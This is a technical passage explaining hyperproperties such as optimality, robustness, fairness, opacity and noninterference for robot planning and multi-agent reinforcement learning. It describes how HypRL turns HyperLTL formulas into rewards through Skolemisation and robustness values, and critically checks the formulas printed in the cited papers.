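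Searching for a policy resembles a third problem, *realizability*, which is to decide whether some strategy's traces satisfy the formula. A strategy chooses outputs from the inputs seen so far. Realizability is undecidable even for formulas with two "for all" quantifiers. Such formulas can require each agent's outputs to depend only on what that agent sees, and Pnueli and Rosner showed in 1990 that finding strategies for several agents with different views is undecidable. The problem becomes decidable if the designer fixes a finite state graph in advance and decides only which controllable transitions to remove.

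## Which requirements on a learned policy need more than one run to state?

Requirements other than secrecy can also involve comparing runs. In *Hyperproperties for Robotics*, Wang, Nalluri and Pajic (2019) wrote three ordinary aims of robot planning as HyperLTL formulas: taking the shortest path, coping with disturbances and keeping the robot's location private. All three depend on runs that the robot does not take. For example, watching a robot reach its goal in nine steps does not show whether it could have reached it in eight.

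Their running example has six rooms:

$$\begin{matrix} s_3 & s_4 & s_5\\ s_0 & s_1 & s_2 \end{matrix}$$

The robot starts in $s_0$, moves between neighbouring rooms and must reach $s_4$ or $s_5$. A plan here is a fixed list of actions, which is simpler than a policy because the robot does not react to what it sees on the way. For example, the plan "up, right" leads through $s_3$ to $s_4$.

### Optimality

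A run is a shortest one if no run from the same start reaches the goal sooner. With $g$ for "at the goal", the requirement is

$$\exists\tau_1.\forall\tau_2.\;\neg g_{\tau_2}\,\mathbf{U}\,g_{\tau_1}.$$

No run $\tau_2$ may reach the goal before $\tau_1$ does. This has the same form as the wildfire rule that keeps the medic out of a burning cell until the firefighter gets there. In the six rooms, "up, right" and "right, up" both qualify because ties are allowed.

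Wang and colleagues print a different formula, which does not enforce a shortest path. It requires $\mathbf{F}\,g_{\tau_1}$ and $\mathbf{F}(g_{\tau_1}\to\mathbf{F}\,g_{\tau_2})$. The second condition holds if the implication is true at even one step, and the implication is true whenever $\tau_1$ is not at the goal, which is normally the case at step 0. Any run that reaches the goal therefore passes, however long it takes. They do report a shortest path for a ten-by-ten grid, so their code may check something stronger.

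For a policy, the two variables range over different sets: $\tau_1$ over the runs the policy produces, and $\tau_2$ over all runs possible in the environment. Chance makes the formula too strict, because a poor policy can beat a good one on a particular run by luck. In an MDP it makes more sense to compare expected arrival times, which can be done with an ordinary reward of −1 per step for any policy that is sure to arrive. Optimality therefore doesn't need a special reward, even though it takes several runs to state, because the learner already compares policies when it searches for the one with the highest return.

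### Robustness

A plan is robust if it still works when something goes slightly wrong. Wang and colleagues consider two kinds of trouble. In the first, the robot may start in any of several rooms. Writing $S$ for "starts in one of the possible rooms", we need a plan for which every run with the same actions reaches the goal:

$$\exists\tau_1.\forall\tau_2.\;s_{0,\tau_1}\wedge\Big(\big(S_{\tau_2}\wedge\mathbf{G}(\text{action}_{\tau_1}=\text{action}_{\tau_2})\big)\to(\mathbf{F}\,g_{\tau_1}\wedge\mathbf{F}\,g_{\tau_2})\Big).$$

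If the robot may start in $s_0$ or $s_1$, "up, right" is robust, because from $s_1$ it leads to $s_5$. Wang and colleagues use an implication arrow in their general definition, but print "and" in its place in the formula for uncertain starts. With "and", the formula requires every run in the building to use the same actions, which is false as soon as the robot has a choice.

The second kind of fault replaces at most one action with another. The condition on $\tau_2$ becomes $\mathbf{G}\big(\text{action}_{\tau_1}\neq\text{action}_{\tau_2}\to\mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{G}(\text{action}_{\tau_1}=\text{action}_{\tau_2})\big)$, which means that once the actions have differed, they must match from then on. The plan "up, right" fails this test because the robot ends in $s_2$ if the fault changes the first move to "right". On larger grids, the plans that pass keep the robot away from obstacles.

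Both formulas compare outcomes. A stricter requirement compares the decisions themselves, so that nearly equal observations lead to nearly equal actions. For a car that steers by camera, with observations $o$ and steering angles $a$, one can write

$$\forall\tau_1.\forall\tau_2.\;\big(|a_{\tau_1}-a_{\tau_2}|\le\delta\big)\;\mathbf{W}\;\big(|o_{\tau_1}-o_{\tau_2}|>\varepsilon\big).$$

$\mathbf{W}$ is "weak until", which is like "until" except that the right-hand side need not ever hold if the left-hand side always does. The steering angles must stay within $\delta$ of each other for as long as the observations stay within $\varepsilon$. Two runs are enough to show a violation, so the requirement is a 2-safety property, and a learner can look for violations by comparing pairs of episodes.

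The stricter version, which compares actions, rules out some good policies. Suppose a robot must pass an obstacle on the left or the right, depending on where it is. A sensible policy will make opposite choices at some pair of neighbouring positions. Both runs reach the goal, so a formula about outcomes accepts them, but the formula about actions rejects the policy. Which version is right depends on why one wants robustness. Smooth steering is valuable if sensor noise could make the robot swerve back and forth, but unnecessary if the robot only has to reach the goal.

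### Fairness between runs

Suppose a policy assigns ambulances to emergency calls, and the caller's nationality must make no difference. Nationality is then the *protected attribute*. Let $x$ be everything else the policy sees and $d$ its decision. The requirement is

$$\forall\tau_1.\forall\tau_2.\;(d_{\tau_1}=d_{\tau_2})\;\mathbf{W}\;(x_{\tau_1}\neq x_{\tau_2}).$$

As long as two runs have differed only in nationality, the policy must make the same decisions in both. This is the robustness formula with both tolerances set to zero, and also a form of observational determinism with nationality as the secret.

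The formula uses "weak until" because the more obvious version, "if $x$ is always the same, $d$ is always the same", can let an unfair policy pass. If the policy sends one caller's ambulance late, that decision soon makes the two runs differ in which ambulances are free. The condition "$x$ is always the same" is then false, so the policy satisfies the formula despite the unfair decision. With "weak until", the first unfair decision violates the formula before its consequences appear.

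A policy can satisfy the formula and still treat groups differently. If $x$ includes the caller's district and most people of one nationality live in one district, the policy can send ambulances there late without violating the formula, which compares only calls from the same district. Removing the district from $x$ would force the policy to ignore it, but a dispatcher cannot ignore where the caller is.

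Random decisions need a different formula. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2020) counts symmetry among the hyperproperties. Its example is a protocol that tosses a coin to decide which of two processes goes first, so that neither gains an advantage from its identification number. Two runs of that protocol can end differently, which violates the formula above, but both processes have the same probability of going first. The HypRL experiment on fair allocation concerns fairness between agents rather than between runs that differ in an attribute.

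### Opacity

A secret is *opaque* if every run that has it looks, to an observer, like some run that does not. Take a delivery robot whose secret is its destination, $A$ or $B$, and an observer who sees only part of its movements, $o$. If $A$ labels the runs in which the robot is heading for $A$, we require

$$\forall\tau_1.\exists\tau_2.\;(A_{\tau_1}\leftrightarrow\neg A_{\tau_2})\wedge\mathbf{G}(o_{\tau_1}\leftrightarrow o_{\tau_2}).$$

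For every run to one of the two destinations, the policy must have a possible run to the other that looks the same to an observer throughout. As with generalised noninterference, no finite batch of episodes can refute this requirement.

Wang and colleagues use a weaker form with two "there is" quantifiers, because they need only one private path, not a policy whose runs are all private. In their experiments, the observer sees the robot's grid row. For *initial-state opacity*, the secret is the starting cell, and the solver looks for two runs with the same actions but different starts that both reach the goal. For *current-state opacity*, the secret is the route, and the solver looks for two different routes from one start that look the same to the observer at every step. In one solution, the robot waits in the bottom row for two steps on one route so that its row keeps matching the row on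 the other.

Under the paper's own formula, the plan "up, right" is initial-state opaque in the six rooms, although the paper says it is not. The run from $s_1$ that made the plan robust uses the same actions, starts in a different state and reaches the goal.

How much privacy such a twin run gives depends on what the observer knows. If the observer has learned the robot's plan, initial-state opacity still holds because the same plan can start in either cell, but current-state opacity fails because the robot could take the second route but never does. For a policy, then, $\tau_2$ should range over only the runs that the policy produces. If the environment and the policy are both deterministic and the start is fixed, the policy has one run for each destination, and the two runs must look the same to the observer from beginning to end. Where the map does not allow that, the policy has to randomise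 or it will not be opaque.

With a randomised policy, one can ask how often the observer learns the secret. *Planning with Probabilistic Opacity and Transparency* (2024) optimises this frequency. It builds an automaton that recognises the observations that do not reveal the secret, which takes less computation than the usual method of tracking what the observer believes at every step. It combines this automaton with the MDP and a second automaton for the task, then computes the most opaque policy that performs the task well enough. The same construction can also find the policy that is most transparent to the observer.

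### Noninterference between plans

Noninterference can likewise apply to how often a robot succeeds. Andriushchenko, Bartocci and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Hyperproperties*, consider a robot that starts in one of two places, $s_a$ or $s_b$, and tries to reach a target $T$. An attacker who counts how many robots arrive must not be able to tell where they started. With one policy for each start, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the requirement is

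$$\mathbb{P}_{\sigma_1}(s_a\text{ leads to }T)=\mathbb{P}_{\sigma_2}(s_b\text{ leads to }T)\ge\lambda.$$

Without the bound $\lambda$, two robots that never arrive would keep the secret perfectly. If one start is better than the other, the easiest way to make the probabilities equal may be to make the robot fail deliberately from the better one. Andriushchenko and colleagues also let the designer require both policies to take the same action in any state where the attacker can watch.

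Dimitrova and colleagues consider two robots in a warehouse that may be heading for the same place. They want every plan of the first robot to be robust against interference from any plan of the second. So they hold the first robot's plan fixed, vary the second's, and compare the first robot's chances of success. In another example, two policies for a car differ only in whether it enters the opposite lane when another car is coming. If an accident is more likely under the policy that enters the lane, the increase is due to entering it. Their logic, PHL, can express these comparisons because it has quantifiers over policies as well as runs.

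### Solving for plans

To find a plan, Wang and colleagues first work out from the formula how many steps they have to consider. They then replace each quantifier over runs with quantifiers over a starting state and a list of actions of that length. The result is a large formula in first-order logic, which they give to Z3, an SMT solver (a program that decides logical formulas that may include arithmetic). The time in seconds rises steeply with the size of the grid:

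| Requirement | 10×10, 20 steps | 20×20, 40 steps | 40×40, 80 steps | 60×60, 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial-state opacity | 0.14 | 5.2 | 30 | 382 |
| Current-state opacity | 0.12 | 2.9 | 24 | 191 |
| Robustness to the start | 0.24 | 4.7 | 49 | 320 |
| Robustness to one wrong action | 0.15 | 5.5 | 38 | 306 |
| Shortest path | 0.15 | 5.0 | 172 | 244 |

Four minutes is slow for finding a shortest path on a grid of 3,600 cells, which a textbook search algorithm does almost instantly. *AutoHyper* (2023), a paper that tests a HyperLTL model checker on these planning problems, acknowledges that the approach cannot compete with dedicated planners. The advantage of the approach is that one tool handles all five requirements.

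Robots often also have deadlines, which are clumsy to write in HyperLTL. Bonnah, Nguyen and Hoque (2023), in *Motion Planning Using Hyperproperties for Time Window Temporal Logic*, start from a logic with time windows. In it, $[\mathbf{H}^4 P]^{[0,6]}$ means "stay at $P$ for four steps within the window from 0 to 6". Adding quantifiers over runs gives HyperTWTL. Their robot has to be at a starting point by step 2, visit service sites between steps 3 and 8, and land between steps 9 and 13. They write the same five requirements for it (two variants of opacity, two of robustness and one of optimality) and solve them with the solvers Z3 and CVC4. On a ten-by-ten grid, Z3 took 3.9 seconds to find a shortest path within 25 steps and 17.5 seconds to find one within 100.

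Bonnah and colleagues also report that planning is faster in HyperTWTL than in HyperLTL, for example 44 seconds against 64 on a 40×40 grid. This comparison is uninformative because the two formulas describe different tasks. The printed HyperLTL formula has no "eventually" before the places to visit, so it requires being at the start, the service sites and the landing site all at step 0.

Grids leave out the continuous motion of real vehicles. *Task and Motion Planning of Dynamic Systems using Hyperproperties for Signal Temporal Logics* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a planning method for systems with real-valued states, using HyperSTL, a logic for comparing real-valued signals. The method is counterexample-guided. Counterexample-guided methods generally propose a plan, search for a run that makes it fail, add that run to the cases the next plan must handle, and repeat. Zhao, Ye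 and colleagues apply this process recursively when there are several quantifier alternations, and they test it on planning that protects a secret and planning that avoids ambiguity.

### From planning to training

All of these methods need a model of the environment. Learning without one is much less developed, and progress varies by requirement.

At least one training method addresses opacity. In *Hyperproperty-Constrained Secure Reinforcement Learning*, Bonnah, Nguyen and Hoque (2025) train a robot for pick-ups and deliveries under opacity and other security constraints written in HyperTWTL. The algorithm, dynamic Boltzmann softmax learning, estimates future value with a weighted average over actions, and the weights shift towards the best action as training proceeds. They report better results than two baseline algorithms. A dissertation on the same logic, *Formal approaches to security-aware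 robotic motion planning using hyperproperties*, describes this kind of learning as maximising the expected sum of rewards subject to the HyperTWTL constraints. The robot thus has an ordinary reward for its deliveries and the hyperproperty limits how it may earn that reward, whereas HypRL and HyPOLE derive the reward from the formula.

Reinforcement learning researchers have long worked on robustness under other names. They disturb the observations or actions during training, or penalise a policy whose action changes a lot when its observation changes a little. This penalty is close to the two-run formula for the steering car, but applying it doesn't require HyperLTL. Researchers have used the HyperLTL and HyperTWTL versions of robustness described above only for planning.

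Work on noninterference still relies on a known MDP, either to check the property (Dimitrova and colleagues) or to compute controllers that satisfy it (Andriushchenko and colleagues). The fairness formula above is only a specification here, without a planning or training experiment that uses it.

The two main learning frameworks, HypRL and HyPOLE, could accept several of these formulas, but neither has been used to train a policy on them. Hsu and colleagues test HypRL on safe planning, the domino puzzle of Post's correspondence problem, a treasure-hunting game and the wildfire task. Rafieioskouei and colleagues test HyPOLE on the wildfire task and on battles in the video game StarCraft II, with formulas for tactics such as concentrating fire on one enemy or holding a narrow pass. Nearly all of these tests concern several agents acting together, which is a different use of trace variables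 from those discussed so far in this section.

### Is a relation between two agents a hyperproperty?

In the classical definition of a hyperproperty, the traces are alternative runs of one system. In the wildfire task, the firefighter's trace and the medic's come from the same episode, so we can treat the two agents as one system whose labels record both positions. "The agents stay within two cells of each other" is then a property of one joint run, as is any rule against collisions. We can check the distance requirement one episode at a time and express it in plain LTL.

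Rafieioskouei and colleagues answer that the quantifiers add something. In their view, shaped rewards implicitly have the form "for all, for all", and "for all, there is" lets the medic's decisions depend on the firefighter's. Hsu and colleagues make the same argument for HypRL. The four pairs of runs from the previous section are enough to test it. The firefighter goes through $c$ or through $e$, and the medic goes to $g$ or through $e$. Only one pairing breaks the distance rule, the firefighter through $c$ with the medic to $g$. Now suppose the policies produce only the following episodes:

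| Episodes that occur (firefighter, medic) | Every episode complies | "For all, for all" | "For all, there is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (through c, through e) and (through e, to g) | yes | false | true |
| (through c, to g) and (through e, through e) | no | false | true |
| (through c, through e) and (through e, through e) | yes | true | true |

In the first row, the medic adapts perfectly and no episode breaks the rule. "For all, for all" is false only because it also counts a pairing that never happens. In the second row, half of the episodes may break the rule, yet "for all, there is" is true because the medic has a suitable run, even though it uses that run at the wrong time. "For all, for all" implies the plain requirement on joint runs, which in turn implies "for all, there is". A designer would normally want the plain requirement.

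A shaped reward scores only the episodes that occur. It is at its maximum in the first row, so it does not generally amount to a "for all, for all" requirement. It does so only if the agents choose independently, because then every pairing occurs. Whether the medic can adapt depends on whether its policy receives enough information to see or predict the firefighter's choice.

"For all, there is" does not express dependence either. It allows the medic to adapt but does not require it, and in the third row the formula is true although the medic does the same thing every time. The order of the quantifiers also fixes who may adapt to whom. Hsu and colleagues complain that a firefighter who ignores the medic may take a route that delays the rescue, but their formula puts the firefighter's trace first, so it lets the medic respond to the firefighter and does not require the firefighter to consider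 the medic.

Dependence between agents is a hyperproperty because stating it requires comparing traces, each of which is a whole episode. The medic is independent of the firefighter if, in any two episodes that differ only in what the firefighter does, the medic behaves the same way in both. If the medic behaves differently in some such pair, the medic depends on the firefighter. Independence here is noninterference in Goguen and Meseguer's original sense, with the firefighter as the first group of users and the medic as the second.

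"For every firefighter run there is a medic run" more closely resembles a statement about ability, that the medic can respond to whatever the firefighter does. Logicians have separate notations for such statements. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2024), in *Hyper Strategy Logic*, distinguish *strategic properties*, which concern what agents can achieve with or against each other, from hyperproperties, which relate several executions of a system. A strategic formula quantifies over strategies, which choose each move based on what has happened so far, as the second player does in the game version of model checking.

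In the training methods, "for all" and "there is" differ even less. In the problem Hsu and colleagues define for HypRL, one trace is drawn from each agent's policy and the formula is evaluated on those traces, so the two quantifiers coincide. Rafieioskouei and colleagues define their problem with sets of traces, but they also calculate the reward from a single joint trace of the episode. Changing "for all" to "there is" does not change that episode's score. In HyPOLE, it changes the input to the medic's policy. An agent with a "for all" variable acts on its own history, while an agent with a "there is" variable also gets a prediction of what the earlier agents are doing. In practice, then, the quantifier specifies which agent should model which. That can be useful, but the same specification could be added to a requirement in plain LTL.

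Some multi-agent tasks do require a true hyperproperty. The warehouse requirement of Dimitrova and colleagues, for example, compares the first robot's chances under different plans of the second. Hsu and colleagues present a different kind of case with Deep Sea Treasure, a benchmark in which a submarine can fetch a small treasure nearby or a larger one further away. The task has only one submarine, but HypRL treats two of its possible runs as if they belonged to two agents and relates them with "for all, there is". This is the classical use of trace variables, though it is labelled multi-agent.

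## How is such a formula turned into a reward?

Designers usually train agents for tasks like the wildfire one with a *shaped reward*, which gives points for intermediate achievements and deducts them for faults. The point values can change the resulting plan. Hsu and colleagues first give 50 points for each fire and 10 for each victim, and deduct 100 if the agents lose contact or the medic enters a fire. In one plan that suits these values, the firefighter follows a-b-c-f-i and the medic follows the pacing run a-d-a-d-g-h-e-f. If the designer swaps the values of fires and victims, the best plan becomes a-d-e-f-i-f-c for the firefighter and a-d-g-d-e-f for the medic. The medic then reaches the second victim at step 5 instead of step 7, but the firefighter reaches the last fire at step 6 instead of step 4.

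HypRL computes the reward from the formula instead. Its method extends earlier work on formulas about a single run.

### Training from a formula about one run

*Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) surveys this earlier work. The learner is given a formula that is true or false of each run, and must find a policy that maximises the probability of satisfying it in an MDP whose transition probabilities are unknown. For a warehouse robot that has to reach a target $g$ and avoid obstacles $o$, the formula is $\mathbf{F}\,g\wedge\mathbf{G}\,\neg o$. Jothimurugan and colleagues argue that a hand-made reward mixes a specification of what the robot should achieve with signals that help it learn. A formula provides only the specification, so a learning method still has to supply the signals.

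When every episode lasts the same number of steps, a simple reward is 1 at the end of the episode if the run satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected return equals the probability of satisfying the formula, so the same policies maximise both. Discounting multiplies every return by the same factor, so it does not change the ranking of policies.

Nothing so simple works when runs have no time limit. Suppose a robot must eventually reach a certain room. One action takes it there immediately half the time and otherwise traps it forever. Another action takes it into a corridor, from which it gets through to the room with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. The corridor is the better choice because the robot is sure to arrive eventually. But suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for each step in the room, with discount factor $\gamma$. The expected returns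 are then

$$\text{gamble: }\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}\qquad\text{corridor: }\frac{\varepsilon\gamma^2}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\varepsilon)}.$$

The corridor has the higher return only if $\varepsilon>(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, a threshold of about 0.0101 for $\gamma=0.99$. A designer who does not know $\varepsilon$ cannot choose a discount factor that is sure to favour the corridor. Alur and colleagues proved in 2021 that for some formulas about infinite runs, no discounted reward works in every MDP, even if the reward can depend on the whole history.

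Unlimited time also rules out a guarantee that learning theorists usually want, that a known number of samples will probably produce a nearly optimal policy. Suppose a robot faces two doors, one that never opens and one that opens with a tiny probability on each try. If it keeps trying the second door, it is certain to get through eventually. But for any fixed number of tries, that probability can be so small that the robot will probably see neither door open and be unable to tell them apart. The guarantee is possible for formulas that can be decided within a fixed number of steps, and HypRL is in this easier setting because its episodes have a fixed length.

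The reward at the end of the episode is correct but *sparse*. An untrained agent rarely satisfies a complicated formula by chance, so almost every episode gets a reward of 0 and the agent has little to learn from. The two main ways to give it more feedback are to track its progress with an automaton and to score how close it came to satisfying the formula.

### Tracking progress with an automaton

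Standard learning algorithms are designed for rewards that depend only on the current state and action. But a drone that has to visit a tower and then return to base should be rewarded for being at base only after it has visited the tower, and its position does not show whether it has.

An automaton can supply the missing memory. Here it needs three modes: "tower not yet visited", "tower visited" and "back at base". The learner's state becomes a pair (position, mode), and the designer can give a reward whenever the mode advances. A *reward machine*, one of the versions Jothimurugan and colleagues list, is such an automaton with rewards attached to its transitions.

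Rewards for partial progress can mislead the learner. In one of the survey's examples, a robot can pass through either of two corners on its way to a region $B$, but only one has a direct path to $B$. If both corners earn the same reward, the robot may learn to go to the wrong one. The DiRL algorithm deals with this by splitting the formula into a graph of subtasks, such as "get from the start to the upper corner without hitting an obstacle". It trains a policy for each subtask, estimates the policy's probability of success, and chooses the path through the graph with the largest product of probabilities. Since each subtask starts wherever the previous one ended, DiRL works outwards from the start, much like Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths. Its choices are not guaranteed to be optimal, but on a robotic pick-and-place task it did better than earlier methods with fewer than 400,000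 samples.

An automaton can also read zipped traces, so this approach extends to formulas with only "for all" quantifiers, but it can require too many states. On a three-by-three grid, the firefighter and the medic have $9\times 9=81$ joint positions. Tracking which of the three fires are out and which of the two victims are safe multiplies this by up to 32, for a total of at most 2,592 states. That is manageable, but the number grows quickly with more agents, cells and tasks. Hsu and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier method that combines a multi-agent MDP with one automaton for the whole team. HypRL instead bases the reward on a score of how close the traces come to satisfying the formula.

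### The problem HypRL sets out to solve

The input is an MDP with unknown probabilities and a HyperLTL formula $\varphi$ with $n$ trace variables. The output is one policy for each variable. In the June 2025 version of the paper, Hsu and colleagues define the best policies as

$$(\pi_1^\star,\dots,\pi_n^\star)\in\operatorname*{arg\,max}_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n}\;\Pr_{\zeta_1\sim\pi_1,\dots,\zeta_n\sim\pi_n}\big[(\mathrm{Tr}(\zeta_1),\dots,\mathrm{Tr}(\zeta_n))\models\varphi\big].$$

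Here $\zeta_i$ is a run drawn from policy $\pi_i$, and $\mathrm{Tr}(\zeta_i)$ is its trace. Under this definition, "for all" and "there is" coincide.

Hsu and colleagues' NeurIPS poster changes the definition so that each policy supplies a *set* of sampled runs, and each quantifier ranges over the set for its variable. The poster's example uses the firefighter's and medic's runs from the explanation of alternation above, but with a slightly different formula. Both pairs that include the medic's run a-d-g-d-d fail it, and both pairs that include a-b-e-f-i satisfy it. "For all, there is" holds because a-b-e-f-i works with either firefighter run, and Hsu and colleagues give it probability 1. They give "for all, for all" probability 0.5, again the share of pairs that comply, although these sets fail that formula under the poster's own definition.

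Under the new definition, the answer also depends on how many runs are drawn, which the poster doesn't specify. Suppose that, for a given firefighter run, the medic picks a suitable run one time in ten. If fifty medic runs are drawn, at least one is suitable with probability $1-0.9^{50}$, or about 0.995. A medic who usually fails can therefore almost always satisfy "there is" if the sample is large enough. The training method avoids this problem because it still computes the reward from one run per variable, as in the earlier definition.

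### Replacing "there is" with a function

HypRL first removes the quantifier alternation by *Skolemisation*, which replaces each "there is" variable with a Skolem function. For two variables,

$$\forall\tau_1.\exists\tau_2.\;\psi(\tau_1,\tau_2)\iff\exists m.\forall\tau_1.\;\psi(\tau_1,m(\tau_1)).$$

If every firefighter run has a suitable medic run, one can pick one for each and record the choices in a function $m$. Conversely, if there is such a function, it provides the suitable run. The wildfire formula becomes

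$$\exists m.\forall\tau_1.\;(\psi_{\text{fire}}\wedge\psi'_{\text{save}}\wedge\psi'_{\text{dist}}\wedge\psi'_{\text{safe}}),$$

where $m(\tau_1)$ takes the place of $\tau_2$ throughout:

- $\psi_{\text{fire}}$ does not mention the medic, so it stays the same.
- $\psi'_{\text{save}}$ is $\mathbf{F}\,g_{m(\tau_1)}\wedge\mathbf{F}\,f_{m(\tau_1)}$.
- $\psi'_{\text{dist}}$ is $\mathbf{G}(\text{distance}(\tau_1,m(\tau_1))<3)$.
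- $\psi'_{\text{safe}}$ is $(\neg i_{m(\tau_1)}\mathbf{U}\,i_{\tau_1})\wedge(\neg f_{m(\tau_1)}\mathbf{U}\,f_{\tau_1})\wedge(\neg c_{m(\tau_1)}\mathbf{U}\,c_{\tau_1})$.

In a longer formula, the function for each "there is" variable takes as input the traces of all the "for all" variables before it. With quantifiers $\forall\tau_1.\exists\tau_2.\forall\tau_3.\exists\tau_4$, the function for $\tau_2$ takes $\tau_1$, and the function for $\tau_4$ takes $\tau_1$ and $\tau_3$. If no "for all" comes before a "there is" variable, its function takes no input and returns a single trace.

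The learner now has to find a policy for the firefighter and a function $m$ for the medic. Training adjusts both, so the firefighter can help by taking a route the medic can keep up with. "For all" covers only the runs that the firefighter's learned policy produces, not every route through the grid.

A Skolem function receives the firefighter's whole run, but the medic has to move before the firefighter has finished. HypRL therefore builds the medic's policy from the firefighter's run so far. At step $k$, the medic's network receives $m$ applied to the first $k$ steps of the firefighter's trace and returns the medic's next action. Taken literally, this is circular, because $m$ is what the network is supposed to learn. The workable reading is that the network chooses the medic's next move from what the firefighter has done up to then. The medic is then in the same position as the second player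 in the game version of model checking.

### The robustness rules

The second step replaces true and false with a number, the *robustness value* $\rho$. In 2016, Derya Aksaray and colleagues combined Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, with robustness values for a temporal logic other than LTL. In 2017, Xiao Li, Cristian-Ioan Vasile and Calin Belta used robustness values to train single agents with a version of LTL for finite runs. HypRL extends their rules to several traces.

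The smallest formulas now have the form $f(L(s))<c$, where $f$ turns the labels of a state $s$ into a number, such as a distance, and $c$ is a threshold. The robustness of every other formula is computed from the robustness of these. Let $\rho_i(\psi)$ be the robustness of $\psi$ on the part of the trace from step $i$ to the last step $k$.

| Formula | Robustness $\rho_i$ |
|---|---|
| $f(L(s))<c$ | $c-f(L(s_i))$ |
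| $\neg\psi$ | $-\rho_i(\psi)$ |
| $\psi_1\wedge\psi_2$ | the smaller of $\rho_i(\psi_1)$ and $\rho_i(\psi_2)$ |
| $\psi_1\vee\psi_2$ | the larger of $\rho_i(\psi_1)$ and $\rho_i(\psi_2)$ |
| $\mathbf{X}\,\psi$ | $\rho_{i+1}(\psi)$, or the lowest possible value $\rho_{\min}$ at the last step |
| $\mathbf{G}\,\psi$ | $\min_{i\le j\le k}\rho_j(\psi)$ |
| $\mathbf{F}\,\psi$ | $\max_{i\le j\le k}\rho_j(\psi)$ |
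| $\psi_1\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi_2$ | $\max_{i\le j\le k}\min\big(\rho_j(\psi_2),\ \min_{i\le l<j}\rho_l(\psi_1)\big)$ |

The value of "and" is the smaller of its two parts' values, because a conjunction holds only as strongly as its weaker part. "Always" is an "and" over all the steps, so its value is the lowest at any step, while the value of "eventually" is the highest. For "until", each step $j$ at which $\psi_2$ might come true has a score, which is the lowest among the value of $\psi_2$ at $j$ and the values of $\psi_1$ at all earlier steps. The value of "until" is the highest of these scores.

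Hsu and colleagues print ranges for "always", "eventually" and "until" that stop just before step $k$. If these ranges are taken literally, an agent that reaches its goal on the last step would get no credit. The table includes the last step.

A positive value means the trace satisfies the formula, and a negative value means it does not. A value of zero can mean either, because if $f$ equals $c$, then $f<c$ is false and its negation is true, but both score 0.

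The rule for "until" is easiest to follow on an example. One part of the wildfire formula, $\neg c_{\tau_2}\,\mathbf{U}\,c_{\tau_1}$, keeps the medic out of cell $c$ until the firefighter gets there. Hsu and colleagues score being in a cell as "distance to the cell is below 1", which gives 1 minus the distance. By the negation rule, staying out of the cell scores the distance minus 1. Suppose the firefighter starts a-b-c and the medic starts a-b-e:

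| Step | Firefighter in $c$ | Medic not in $c$ | Score if "until" ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At step 2 the firefighter is in $c$, which scores 1, but the medic was next to $c$ at step 1, which scores 0. The lowest value counts, so the score for step 2 is 0. The highest of the three scores is 0, even though the medic never entered the fire.

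### From robustness to a reward at every step

To apply these rules to several agents, HypRL zips their traces. The reward at step $k$ is the robustness of everything that has happened up to then:

$$R(s_k,a_k)=\rho\big(\mathrm{zip}(t_1[0{:}k],\dots,t_n[0{:}k]),\ \psi\big),$$

where $t_i[0{:}k]$ is agent $i$'s trace from step 0 to step $k$, and $\psi$ is the body of the Skolemised formula. The learner thus gets feedback at every step instead of one verdict at the end.

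The score of an "eventually" requirement can only rise as the run gets longer, because it is the score of the best step so far. An "always" requirement about single steps is scored by the worst step so far, so its score can only fall. For example, once the agents have broken the distance rule, no later reward in that episode can be higher than the score of their worst step.

Since "and" takes a minimum, only the worst-scoring part of the formula affects the reward. At the start of the wildfire task, that part is the firefighter's distance to $i$, which is four moves, so the first reward is $1-4=-3$. If the firefighter then moves to $b$, the reward rises to −2 whether the medic moves to $b$, moves to $d$ or stays put, so the medic gets no sign of which first move was best. A shaped reward that adds points for separate achievements does not hide progress in this way, but the designer has to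 choose the points.

Since $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,\psi$ depends only on the last step of a finite trace, its robustness is the score of that step. Hsu and colleagues use this form in an experiment on sharing a resource. They acknowledge that it is strange on finite traces, but say that the robustness function favours using the resource as often as possible. This is not true of the robustness of a complete run, which depends only on the last step. It is closer to true of HypRL's return, which adds up the rewards of all prefixes and so counts every step of the episode, since each is the last step of one prefix.

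The rest is ordinary reinforcement learning, with $R(s_k,a_k)$ as the reward. In each round of training, the agents act, the robustness function scores the zipped trace, and the algorithm updates the policies. Hsu and colleagues' equations for the return leave out the reward of the step immediately after the current one, but the standard algorithms they run include it.

Hsu and colleagues use three existing algorithms:

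- DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action, then usually picks the action with the highest estimate.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy directly and limits how far each update can move it.
- CQ-learning begins by training each agent as if it were alone, and later adds information about other agents where they affect one another.

The quantifiers have a visible role only with CQ-learning. While the agents learn separately, Hsu and colleagues write the specification with "for all, for all", so that neither agent depends on the other. They switch to "for all, there is" when the algorithm starts to take both agents into account. With DQN on the submarine task, they merge the agents' moves, four each, into sixteen combined actions. Because the algorithm chooses both moves together, neither agent responds to the other, and swapping the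 quantifiers would not change the training.

The reward depends on the whole run so far, although it is written as $R(s_k,a_k)$, as if it depended only on the current state and action. The drone example with the tower and the base has the same problem. Hsu and colleagues describe the state in the wildfire task as the agents' grid coordinates, which do not show which fires are out. An automaton would add this memory, which HypRL's description of the state lacks.

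HypRL also assumes that the agents share a reward and can see the whole environment. Rafieioskouei and colleagues developed HyPOLE for agents that each see only part of it.

### Choosing the distances and thresholds

The rules for combining scores are mechanical, but someone has to supply $f$ and $c$ for each basic requirement. According to the NeurIPS poster, HypRL automatically converts any HyperLTL specification into a reward function, but in a footnote to the June 2025 paper, Hsu and colleagues say they wrote the robustness functions by hand and planned to build a tool to do this. Even with such a tool, a designer would have to choose what to measure and where to set the threshold. Hsu and colleagues made the following choices.

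| Requirement | Condition | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| An agent is in its goal cell | distance to goal < 1 | 1 − distance |
| Two agents are in different cells | −distance < −1 | distance − 1 |
| Firefighter and medic are in range | distance < 3 | 3 − distance |
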